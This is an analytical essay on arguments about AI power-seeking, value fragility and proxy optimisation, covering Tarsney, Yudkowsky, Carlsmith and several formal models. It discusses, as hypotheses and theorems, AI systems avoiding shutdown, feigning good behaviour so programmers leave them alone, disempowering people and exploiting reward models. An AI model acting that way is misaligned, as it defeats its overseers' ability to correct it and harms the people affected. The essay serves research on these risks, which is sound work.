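In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original claim against Gallow and Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). For Tarsney, one position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). If a position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it widens the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, almost any such agent will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. This partly answers Gallow's point about the sacrifices involved in pursuing power, though it doesn't show how large a sacrifice the agent would make.

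Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so there may be no fact about which position is more powerful. For example, with four possible outcomes, one position might let an agent veto any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to each of the others gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to each of the others gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Predicting which position an agent will choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

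Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help achieve nearly every goal. The argument predicts little where many agents of similar strength hold one another in check. The formal case is therefore strongest for a machine without serious rivals, which is also an assumption of the paperclip story. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about, but he doesn't argue that real systems will have anything like random goals.

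### Its own options and other people's

Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. This tendency is mostly compatible with an agent causing an irreversible outcome. "Keeping options open" describes what agents with many different goals have in common, and none of them need care about options as such. The agent in the shutdown example knows its rewards. If C has the highest, the agent stays on to reach C, and A and B are of no use to it. The three-in-four chance of staying on is the estimate of an outside observer who doesn't know the rewards.

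After the agent settles in C it can never leave, and its power falls from 3/4 to 1/2, the same as if it had shut down. It has given up its other options to reach its goal. A paperclip maximiser might likewise keep steel and energy in reserve while it worked out how best to use them, and then turn them into paperclips. C is permanent because the modeller gave it no exit, so in the real world something else, such as physical loss or the machine's resistance, would have to make the change permanent.

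Other people's options don't appear in the formula for power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, so deferential that any of them could have any topping by asking. Each has absolute power, and nobody loses any as a result. That changes when they want different pizzas and won't defer, because then one person gets a topping only if the others can't prevent it. An agent whose goals conflict with people's therefore has a reason to remove their options while keeping its own. How strong the reason is depends on the case. Gallow points out that a world without people might offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on her. Turner and colleagues had no theorem about when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

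### When the means becomes the goal

An agent that values resources only as a means will give them up once they have served their purpose. Training could instead produce an agent that values the means for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for the sake of her health. An AI assistant that concludes she likes vegetables will cook more of them, when it could be looking for a healthier ice cream. Developers often train a reward function on people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, and people tend to choose the stretch that leads to a good outcome. The learned reward for a state then includes some of the reward that people expect to follow from it.

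Even a little of this can be disastrous. Suppose an agent waits in a state with reward 0 and has a 1 in 100 chance at each step of moving to a stepping stone, where the reward is -1. From there it can stay or go to the goal, where the reward is 100, and then return to waiting. A full round takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it assigns 5 to the stepping stone. Under the learned reward, a full round averages about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone gives 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of -1 at every step, which is the worst possible average.

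Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however small, has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. The proof covers only this three-state example, but they expect trouble wherever the agent can't often revisit the states people really want and can easily revisit some unrewarding state on the way there. They describe a 2018 experiment in which an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

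They also derive a different motive for avoiding shutdown. If people want a system to shut down, they will tend to approve of steps towards shutdown, and the learned reward may then be higher for those steps. The system could get more reward by repeating them than by switching off.

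## Smiling faces, lost boredom and the uniform world

Two of Yudkowsky's examples describe what a powerful optimiser would make from the resources it gathered. In one, a system that learned about happiness from smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny smiles. In the other, a system that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom repeats its favourite experience forever. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, both systems start from an aim that a sensible person might endorse.

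### The smile detector

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines an "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would train a simple machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what this machine had learned into a far more intelligent one as its basic values, so that it was rewarded when people were happy and punished when they were unhappy.

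Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited. He asked whether a network that had learned to tell smiles from frowns would also classify a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it would, a superintelligence with those values might cover the galaxy in such pictures. The programmers would get no warning, because a weak system would appear to work while pleasing people was its only way to produce smiles. Once the system could build with single molecules, it could make the pictures directly.

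A reader of Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), a blog post about the same proposal, suggested that the early good behaviour could be strategic. Even a short period of mass production would yield far more smiles than the programmers ever could, and a system that understood this would please them mainly so that they left it alone.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected to a draft of the chapter, writing that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. In a mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky, he added that the example relied on primitive systems that "fail trivially". He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, which would not mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person.

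Yudkowsky replied that telling two pictures apart is easy, but deciding which of them to count as a smile is a different problem. There are 16 possible black-and-white images of four pixels, and 65,536 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. After a teacher has labelled ten of the images, 64 of those ways still fit the labels. For realistic images, vastly more would remain, so the answer for a new image depends on how the system generalises. People have no fixed rule. They say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint, and they reject the molecular smiley because they can see what the machine would do with it.

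He also argued that a perfect smile detector would not help, because a superintelligence that counted exactly the right facial expressions could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them.

Hibbard was right that a good recogniser can tell a drawing from a face, as AI models now do routinely. Yudkowsky's point about generalisation still holds, because a maximiser would search for whatever the recogniser still got wrong. Yudkowsky's example of a perfect smile detector is less fair to Hibbard, who wanted a machine that valued happiness and meant to use smiles as one sign of it. A perfect happiness detector would reject the wired faces. It might still accept a galaxy full of brains in one blissful state, but the fault would then lie in making happiness the only goal.

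### A mind without boredom

Yudkowsky discussed such incomplete values in *Value is Fragile* (2009), claiming that any future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". The value fragility thesis is that a world optimised for slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless when judged by the right ones.

Yudkowsky imagines three minds, each with almost everything that people value. The first lacks only boredom, so it replays a single highly optimised experience until the end of time. The second enjoys the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or has any friends. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He doesn't know whether the third mind is possible. If it is, it would leave a varied world that he still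 considers worthless, so a future can lose its value without becoming uniform.

The post contains little argument. Yudkowsky says a full defence would draw on three-quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias. For the boredom example, though, he points to a standard problem in AI, the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far.

Suppose a machine faces a row of levers, each of which gives a fixed but unknown number of points per pull. The best lever so far gives 9. An untried lever has a 1 in 100 chance of giving 9.5 and otherwise gives 5. The machine will probably lose 4 points by trying it once, but if the new lever is better, the machine gains half a point on that pull and on every later one. Trying the new lever is worthwhile only if more than 792 pulls remain, so the machine should try it with 1,000 left but not with 500.

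A longer future therefore justifies a longer search, but the search can still take up a tiny share of that future. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, describes a machine that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, without repeating any. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. Yudkowsky and Soares chose cheesecake because nobody can calculate the best recipe in advance, so the machine has a reason to experiment. They don't expect a real AI to care about cheesecake.

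A person in the machine's position would want something new even if it were slightly worse. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that evolution gave people boredom to make them explore, but that people now value novelty for its own sake. Nobody needs a new way of breathing or new laws of physics each morning, and changing the colours in a video game level doesn't make it a new level. The novelty that matters lies between these extremes, in activities that teach a person something. A world could therefore vary in countless small details and still be monotonous in Yudkowsky's sense.

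One commenter asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. Plenty of people are happy to win the same way year after year, and others can play Mario Kart thousands of times. They would presumably lose less in a repetitive future than he would, though few of them would choose to repeat a single race forever.

### Would boredom arise anyway?

If boredom evolved because it was useful, we might expect any capable agent to develop it without anyone programming it in. A gold-mining robot, for example, would find little gold if it never got bored of digging in an empty seam.

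The robot would leave an empty seam, but it would never tire of a rich one. An agent that explores only to serve another goal stops when it knows the best option, or is close enough that it would lose more than it gained by looking further. The robot would also have no reason to add a taste for novelty to its values. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding one to taking a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to get somewhere, and someone who loved doing it might open and close one all day instead.

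This reply assumes that the best option stays the best and that the machine can find it. Seams run out, and some problems may never have a final solution. If the levers' payouts drifted over time, the machine would have to keep testing the other levers. Rivals would also keep it testing alternatives, because they could learn to defeat any design that stopped changing. Something that looks like boredom could last as long as the competition did.

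But endless research needn't take up much of the world. A machine could put a thousandth of its resources into laboratories forever and fill the rest with copies of its latest design. The objection shows that some variety might persist, but not that it would be a kind people cared about.

A better hope is that training might produce a taste for novelty by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. The same confusion of means with ends left the agent in Montezuma's Revenge standing on a ladder, but here it could work in people's favour. Yudkowsky and Soares still think the result is very unlikely to match human curiosity or boredom.

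### When the best world is a uniform one

Both examples end in uniformity, but a maximiser's best outcome can also be a mixture. Suppose it controls 100 plots of land and can put either design A, worth 10, or design B, worth 9, on each. If the values add up, covering all the land with A gives 1,000 and each plot switched to B loses a point, so even A's small advantage leaves no plots of B.

Now suppose that each further copy of a design adds less value than the one before. With *a* plots of A and *b* plots of B, let the total value be 10√*a* + 9√*b*, where *a* + *b* = 100. Covering everything with A now gives only 100. At the best split, moving a little land from B to A doesn't change the total, so 5/√*a* = 4.5/√*b*. The ratio of *a* to *b* is therefore 100 to 81, or about 55 plots of A and 45 of B, with a total value of about 134.5. The machine is optimising just as hard as before, but it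 keeps both designs because its objective now has diminishing returns for each.

The best plan is uniform when the total is a sum over separate units of matter, each further copy of a design adds as much as the last, and conditions are the same everywhere. Changing any of these can produce a mixture. If the objective counts pairs of shoes, the value of one plot depends on what is on the others, and the best plan has equal numbers of left and right shoes. If 30 of the 100 plots are marsh, where A is worth only 4 and B is still worth 9, the highest total comes from putting A on the dry land and B on the marsh. But increasing returns favour a single design even more strongly than constant returns do.

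The smile machine meets these conditions if each smile adds one to its score and the same method of making smiles uses the fewest resources everywhere. The cheesecake eater also meets them once it has settled on a recipe. For a mind with human values, boredom is a kind of diminishing return, because it makes the thousandth repetition of an experience worth less than the first. Removing boredom changes 10√*a* + 9√*b* to 10*a* + 9*b*, and the uniform world replaces the mixed one.

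The loss depends on how many different things are worth having. To someone who still gets bored, the world covered in A scores 100 out of a possible 134.5, so it has lost about a quarter of its value. Suppose instead that there are 100 plots and 100 equally good designs, each worth ten times the square root of the number of plots it covers. One plot of each design gives 1,000, and 100 plots of a single design give 100, so the uniform world keeps a tenth of the value. With a million plots and a million designs, it keeps a thousandth. Yudkowsky's claim about boredom is therefore most plausible for a vast universe and for people who value very many different things.

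### Carlsmith on value fragility

The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples in general are rather unusual ways of being slightly wrong, and losing boredom altogether is one of them. Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim that if a precise description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, the value an AI created from it would fall rapidly as the description changed. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a formal argument for this claim, and the closest he finds is extremal Goodhart, the breakdown of a proxy at very high values.

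Here the proxy is a slightly wrong version of the true values. Once extreme optimisation breaks the connection between them, a world's top score on the proxy gives no information about its true value, so the best estimate of that value is the average over all possible worlds. Most possible arrangements of matter are dull, so the one the optimiser picks probably is too.

Carlsmith doesn't regard this as conclusive, because it still has to be shown when and why the connection breaks. It doesn't break for every pair of values. For example, a person who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be content with a paperclip maximiser's universe. The last step also depends on the values of whoever is judging. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might be fairly satisfied with an average arrangement of matter, since most arrangements contain nobody who could suffer. A separate mathematical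 literature proves versions of the claim under stated assumptions.

The argument applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would accept a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or a life of perfect experiences inside a simulation, two of the outcomes Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to remove suffering. Their everyday advice is similar, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer to leave it empty. Carlsmith uses the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to railway lines that share a track through the middle of a city but finish at opposite ends of the map.

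Carlsmith thinks many human beings would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. He doesn't accept that a person could trust nobody else with the future, and perhaps not even the person they will be next year, which would follow if tiny differences were always fatal. One way to avoid this conclusion is to suppose that people would agree if they reflected for long enough, but he calls this an undefended empirical hypothesis. Another is to suppose that people's selfish wants would level off once they had plenty, leaving room for more generous ones. He then asks whether engineers could give an AI wants that level off too. If the argument exaggerates the danger from differences between people, it may also exaggerate the danger from some AI systems.

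The usual picture also has one agent in control. With several, the world would no longer be uniform, but Carlsmith notes that it might not be any better. If each agent filled its own territory with a different office supply, a person who saw no value in paperclips would probably see little in staples or drawing pins. He knows that many people expect a balance of power to help, but says he hasn't found a strong argument for it. It would clearly help if one of the agents shared the person's values. If value grows with the square root of land, an agent with five of the 100 plots can achieve about 22% of what it could with all of them.

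Limiting optimisation matters more for some differences between an AI's values and ours than for others. A paperclip maker produces hardly anything that people value, even if it optimises only weakly. But an assistant with a slightly skewed idea of honesty will behave much like an honest one in ordinary office work, and the difference becomes serious only when it searches for options far outside that range. Carlsmith thinks optimisation must be somewhat extreme for a small error to make the world worthless, but he leaves open how extreme.

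### Machines that know what people value

Hibbard's detector would have learned from faces, voices and gestures, whereas language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about why a galaxy full of smileys would be bad. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised this point with Carlsmith about OpenAI's GPT-4, saying that it didn't seem like a paperclip maximiser and could explain what was wrong with being one.

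Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees with the usual reply that a system can know what people value without caring about it, but thinks the knowledge still matters. Natural selection could not have made early humans aim at spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers begin to shape its behaviour, so training can attach its motives to them. He also notes that good behaviour has carried over fairly well to situations outside training. He argues that people who treat an AI's strange failures as evidence that the problem is hard should count the successes as evidence too.

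In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky also worried that new technology creates cases nobody has thought about. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off a modern patient's life support is murder. This worry is weaker for a system that has read the modern arguments and can reason about new cases, often much as a person would. But an extreme optimiser would choose among arrangements of matter that no writer has considered, and even a very good learned concept might fail on some of them. Carlsmith himself accepts that current methods would not get an AI's values right enough for it to optimise the whole future.

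He answers that nobody should try to build such a system. He would prefer AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which he thinks leaves much more room for error. The crucial motives would concern the system's own actions, much as an honest person refuses to lie now even if one lie would prevent five later. These motives need to be right only in the cases the system actually meets, not in every conceivable case. He compares this to image classifiers, which may be reliable enough to use even though doctored pictures can fool them in ways that would never fool a person.

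Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that obedience would last. The forum post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* quotes their book's warning that a powerful AI might invent "its own sucralose version of subservience". Sucralose is an artificial sweetener that satisfies a taste for sugar without the calories. Similarly, an AI that had come to enjoy carrying out instructions might replace its owners with something that issued easy ones all day. The kind of AI Carlsmith wants would refuse to do this, because nobody had told it to replace anyone and it would care about the instructions in front of it, regardless of how many it could follow later. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that developers can build such an AI, but he still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on the strange motives of machines that are smarter than people.

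## Mathematical models of optimising an incomplete objective

Single cases like the smiling faces and the missing boredom can't show which omissions from an objective are dangerous and which are harmless. Several researchers have built small mathematical models in which they can prove an answer. They start from Russell's remark that an optimiser will often push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. The remark leaves open when this happens, in which direction the variables move, and how much anyone loses.

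### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world, such as happiness or beauty. Each attribute has a numerical level with a lower bound. The true value of a state of the world, U, is a continuous function that rises with every attribute. A second function, C, also rises with every attribute and measures the resources that the state uses. Only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. The person can't list everything that matters, so they give a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

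Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound. To see why, suppose that the proxy leaves out beauty and beauty ends slightly above its bound. The robot could lower beauty a little, which would free resources without changing the proxy, and spend them on something the proxy does count. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy wasn't at its maximum.

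The proof relies on every attribute competing for the same resources. If the robot gained nothing by using up the clean air, it would have no reason to do so. This competition also explains why attributes omitted from the proxy decrease, whereas some of Russell's variables, such as temperature, could increase or decrease. The final state need not be uniform, because the robot may divide the resources among several attributes the proxy counts.

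An attribute's lower bound may be tolerable, so reaching it isn't always a disaster. The second theorem concerns unlimited losses and requires a condition called compactness, which applies to the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least some value *u*. Compactness means roughly that moving in any one direction through these states eventually either exhausts the resources or takes the value below *u*. If this holds for every *u*, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value down to any given level, provided that the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. If it doesn't hold for every *u*, there is no such guarantee.

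Compactness fails when a trade can keep raising the true value without limit. Suppose that *x* + *y* can't exceed 5, the true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Each unit of *x* the robot trades for a unit of *y* then raises the true value by 1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if each attribute brings less and less value per unit of resources as it grows. The diminishing returns that make a mixed world best therefore also make it harmful to leave something out.

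Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about four attributes (L = 4): advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the sum of the attributes' squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy (J = 2). In the simulation, the true value rises at first, levels off and then drops below where it started. This loss occurs whichever two attributes the designers choose.

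Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly, the total climbs to 20 when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy, which counts only revenue and engagement quality, is then 10, so the system continues until diversity and well-being are at 0 and the other two are at about 7.07. The proxy has then risen to 14.1, but the true total has fallen to 14.1, below the original 16.

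These numbers take zero as the lower bound for each attribute. With a sum of squares, pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the loss stops growing once the attribute reaches zero. The example therefore illustrates the first theorem better than the second.

### When losing an attribute makes things worse

Sven Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is too weak a condition in one way and too strong in another. His example has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, both at least 0. The possible states are those with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone.

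In the best possible state, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*) are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximises the proxy instead reduces beauty to 0 and raises happiness to about 4.25, where 2ˣ = 19. If the world starts at (3, 3), its true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), its true value rises from 4 to 4.25, leaving people better off than if they had done nothing.

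Compactness holds from both starting points, so it doesn't distinguish the harmful case from the helpful one. The second theorem applies only if beauty can fall far enough. If beauty had a lower bound of −10, happiness would reach about 4.32 and the total about −5.7, worse than either starting point.

Compactness is too strong because it rules out any scale of value with a floor. If no state can be worth less than 0, then the set of states worth at least 0 includes every state, and the resource constraint alone doesn't limit how far an attribute can fall. But a bad proxy can still do harm on such a scale. Neth maps *x* + *y* into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve, which keeps the states in the same order, so (3, 3) is still better than the state the proxy leads to.

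He suggests two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result.
- Actual Balance: some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends in a state worse than the present one.

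In his example, Minimal Balance holds whatever the starting point. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the first theorem already ensures that the unmentioned attribute will reach its minimum. It is still useful to ask, for a real proxy, whether people would accept the complete loss of this attribute in return for as much as possible of everything the proxy includes. They plainly wouldn't accept the loss of breathable air, but they might accept the loss of variety in the lettering on shop signs.

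Neth also compares the harm from using a proxy with the burden of working out the true value. In his example, maximising the true value would bring about 2.4 more than maximising the proxy, so people should use the proxy if that burden exceeds 2.4. He adds that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon a proxy will start to do harm, which depends on the path the system takes.

### Proxies that pass a test

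A proxy can be wrong even if it leaves nothing out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers researchers who release an agent only if its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and examines whether a disastrous set of values could still pass.

In one model, an optimiser is a rule that takes an objective that scores each state of the world, a starting probability for each state and a level of power *k*, and returns new probabilities. At zero power, the probabilities stay the same. As *k* increases, the expected score never falls, and as *k* grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states with scores close to the maximum. One such rule, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(*k* × score) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A proxy is catastrophic if every optimiser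 that pursues it eventually drives the expected true value to its minimum as *k* increases.

Their example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People would like both trains to go straight on. A turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash. The table shows the values Cross and colleagues give and the probabilities a Boltzmann optimiser produces at *k* = 10 if all four outcomes start out equally likely.

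| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent | Probability at *k* = 0 | Probability at *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 26% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70% |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, so it passes any test that allows disagreement about a quarter of them. At *k* = 100, a crash is more than 99.99% likely.

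Cross and colleagues prove that if the number of states is finite and people regard none of them as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows even one error, because the error could be about the worst state. For a junction with 20 switches, the researchers would need to be right about every one of more than a million settings. The test can allow more errors if people regard many states as perfect. If 99 out of 1,000 states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to score all 99 too low and the worst state too high, so a test that allows fewer than 100 errors rules it out.

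One test of an agent requires its values to be within some margin of human values on all but a small share of states. For a continuous world, such as all the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box, a proof shows that no such test is strict enough to keep a strong optimiser away from the worst state. However small the margin and the share, a proxy can match human values almost everywhere and still have a thin spike of high value at the worst state. Even if the test allows errors on only 0.01% of states, the spike can cover 0.005% of them. A weak optimiser is unlikely to find such a thin spike, but a sufficiently strong one will end up there.

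In another case, the agent cares about every attribute that people care about, but trades them off at different rates. It ends up on the frontier, where nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. But people may consider some points on the frontier bad, and each of those points has a proxy of this kind that leads to it. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many bad meals as it can.

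Suppose the squares of the two attributes can add up to at most 100, and the owner values both equally. The best result is about 7.07 of each, for a total of 14.1. An agent that gives meals ten times the weight of satisfaction chooses about 9.95 and 1.0, for a total of 10.9. The owner loses about a quarter of the possible value, which is bad for the restaurant but far from the worst possible outcome. A proxy of this kind can be fully catastrophic only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural".

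They stress that their proofs show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one. They don't consider the spiked proxy natural, and they expect that with a strict test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with people. To estimate that likelihood, they would need a probability for each set of values that training might produce. Machine learning tends to produce simple functions, which might make an isolated spike unlikely, but the usual mathematical measure of simplicity depends on an arbitrary choice of computing language. Value fragility is a claim about slightly wrong values in general, so the proofs support only the weaker claim that some slightly wrong values are disastrous.

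### Rare but enormous errors

The size of a proxy's errors matters as well as their number. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as the true value plus an error and examines how often very large errors occur. An error has a light tail if large values become rare at least exponentially fast, as on a bell curve, and a heavy tail if they become rare more slowly.

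Their main concern is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Developers use people's ratings to build a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original language model. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and an original distribution Q, it is the sum of P(*x*) × log(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)) over all possible answers *x*.

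Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail completely if the error has a heavy tail. Suppose that an answer from the original model has an error above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. If a new model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 10, for a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million one time in 100,000, its average reward again rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. With a light tail, where the probability is e^(−*t*), the divergence is about 10 in both cases.

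A model can therefore earn an enormous reward, stay very close to the original and be no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it is much milder than a catastrophic proxy because users end up with roughly what they had at the start. The theorem shows only that such models exist. Which model training finds depends on the details, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence from the original would both keep growing, in which case the true value might grow too.

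Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of the true value, the true value can rise without limit as the penalty is relaxed. When they examined two fairly small reward models, the scores seemed to have light tails. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose an examiner marks excellent and terrible essays exactly right but marks middling ones with large errors that follow a wide bell curve. The very highest marks then go to middling essays, so choosing only the top marks will never find the excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between the error and the true value explains why other researchers have measured harm from over-optimisation in trained models even though the tails look light.

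*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption of independence and adds a benign case to the weak and strong forms that El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguished. According to the summary of this work in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), optimisation stays useful if the true goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, but becomes useless and then harmful as the discrepancy's tail gets heavier in comparison. The proofs cover particular families of distributions.

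Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because that would take a mathematical description of the true goal, and developers who had one wouldn't need a proxy. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI and want to limit optimisation, for example by stopping training early or restricting the size of models. The uncertainty is real, but it also weakens their proposal, because developers can't tell where to set the limit without knowing when further optimisation becomes harmful. The claim that harm is a plausible default is a judgement about how many ways a complicated goal can go wrong, and the theorems don't establish it.

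Developers could also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. This works when the size of the reward has no particular meaning. But Kwa and colleagues point out that an agent trading shares should care about profit, and profits have heavy tails. With a capped reward, the agent would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Changing the proxy along the way

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people end up worse off because they leave one proxy in place forever. Replacing the proxy from time to time doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits, such as beauty, for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone can react. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute the proxy omits only to free resources for the proxy.

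The sensitivity of an attribute is the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, small increases in the proxy also increase true value. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of each attribute is 1 divided by twice its level. The sensitivities of revenue and engagement quality start at 1/2, and those of diversity and well-being at 1/14, so the designers are right to begin with the first pair. When all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 1/10, and the designers should stop.

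Another remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that isn't in the proxy, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining this rule with regularly changing the proxy leads to the best possible state, but they acknowledge that protecting a large set of unidentified things is hard.

Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a more modest strategy he calls "chill optimization", in which people use the best proxy they can think of, watch the results, and stop if things seem to be getting worse. This may never reach the best state, but it requires much less knowledge. It can still fail if the harm appears only after a delay, or if something unrelated hides it.

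Both approaches assume that the system lets people change its objective or switch it off, which the argument from instrumental convergence puts in doubt. They also benefit from the fact that nothing in the model is irreversible. If the designers notice a collapse in diversity only after it has happened, they can include diversity in the next proxy and the robot will restore it, but an extinct species could not be restored this way.

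Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) note the further problem in *Extinction Risks from AI* that if people keep correcting a system according to whether they approve of what it does, it can come to treat their approval as the target and look for ways to win it over the long term.

### Choosing at random from the good options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting the optimisation itself. In the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), she imagines a maximiser whose objective is to make money on the stock market and doesn't include avoiding a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top share *q*.

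*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains why this is safer. A quantilizer makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as in the original distribution. If one human trade in a million would crash the market, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 makes such a trade at most once in 10,000 trades. A KL penalty does not cap this ratio. In the heavy-tailed example, the new model made one kind of answer ten million times as likely, with a KL divergence of only 0.15.

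Taylor's guarantee is that a quantilizer's actions do, on average, at most 1/*q* times as much hidden harm (harm that the proxy doesn't measure) as human actions do, as long as no action has hidden benefits. Suppose instead that half of all human actions do 100 points of hidden good and half do 100 points of hidden harm, so that the average is zero. If the harmful half get the higher proxy scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 chooses only harmful actions. Larger hidden benefits could offset larger hidden harms in this average, so Carey finds no guarantee when hidden benefits have no upper limit.

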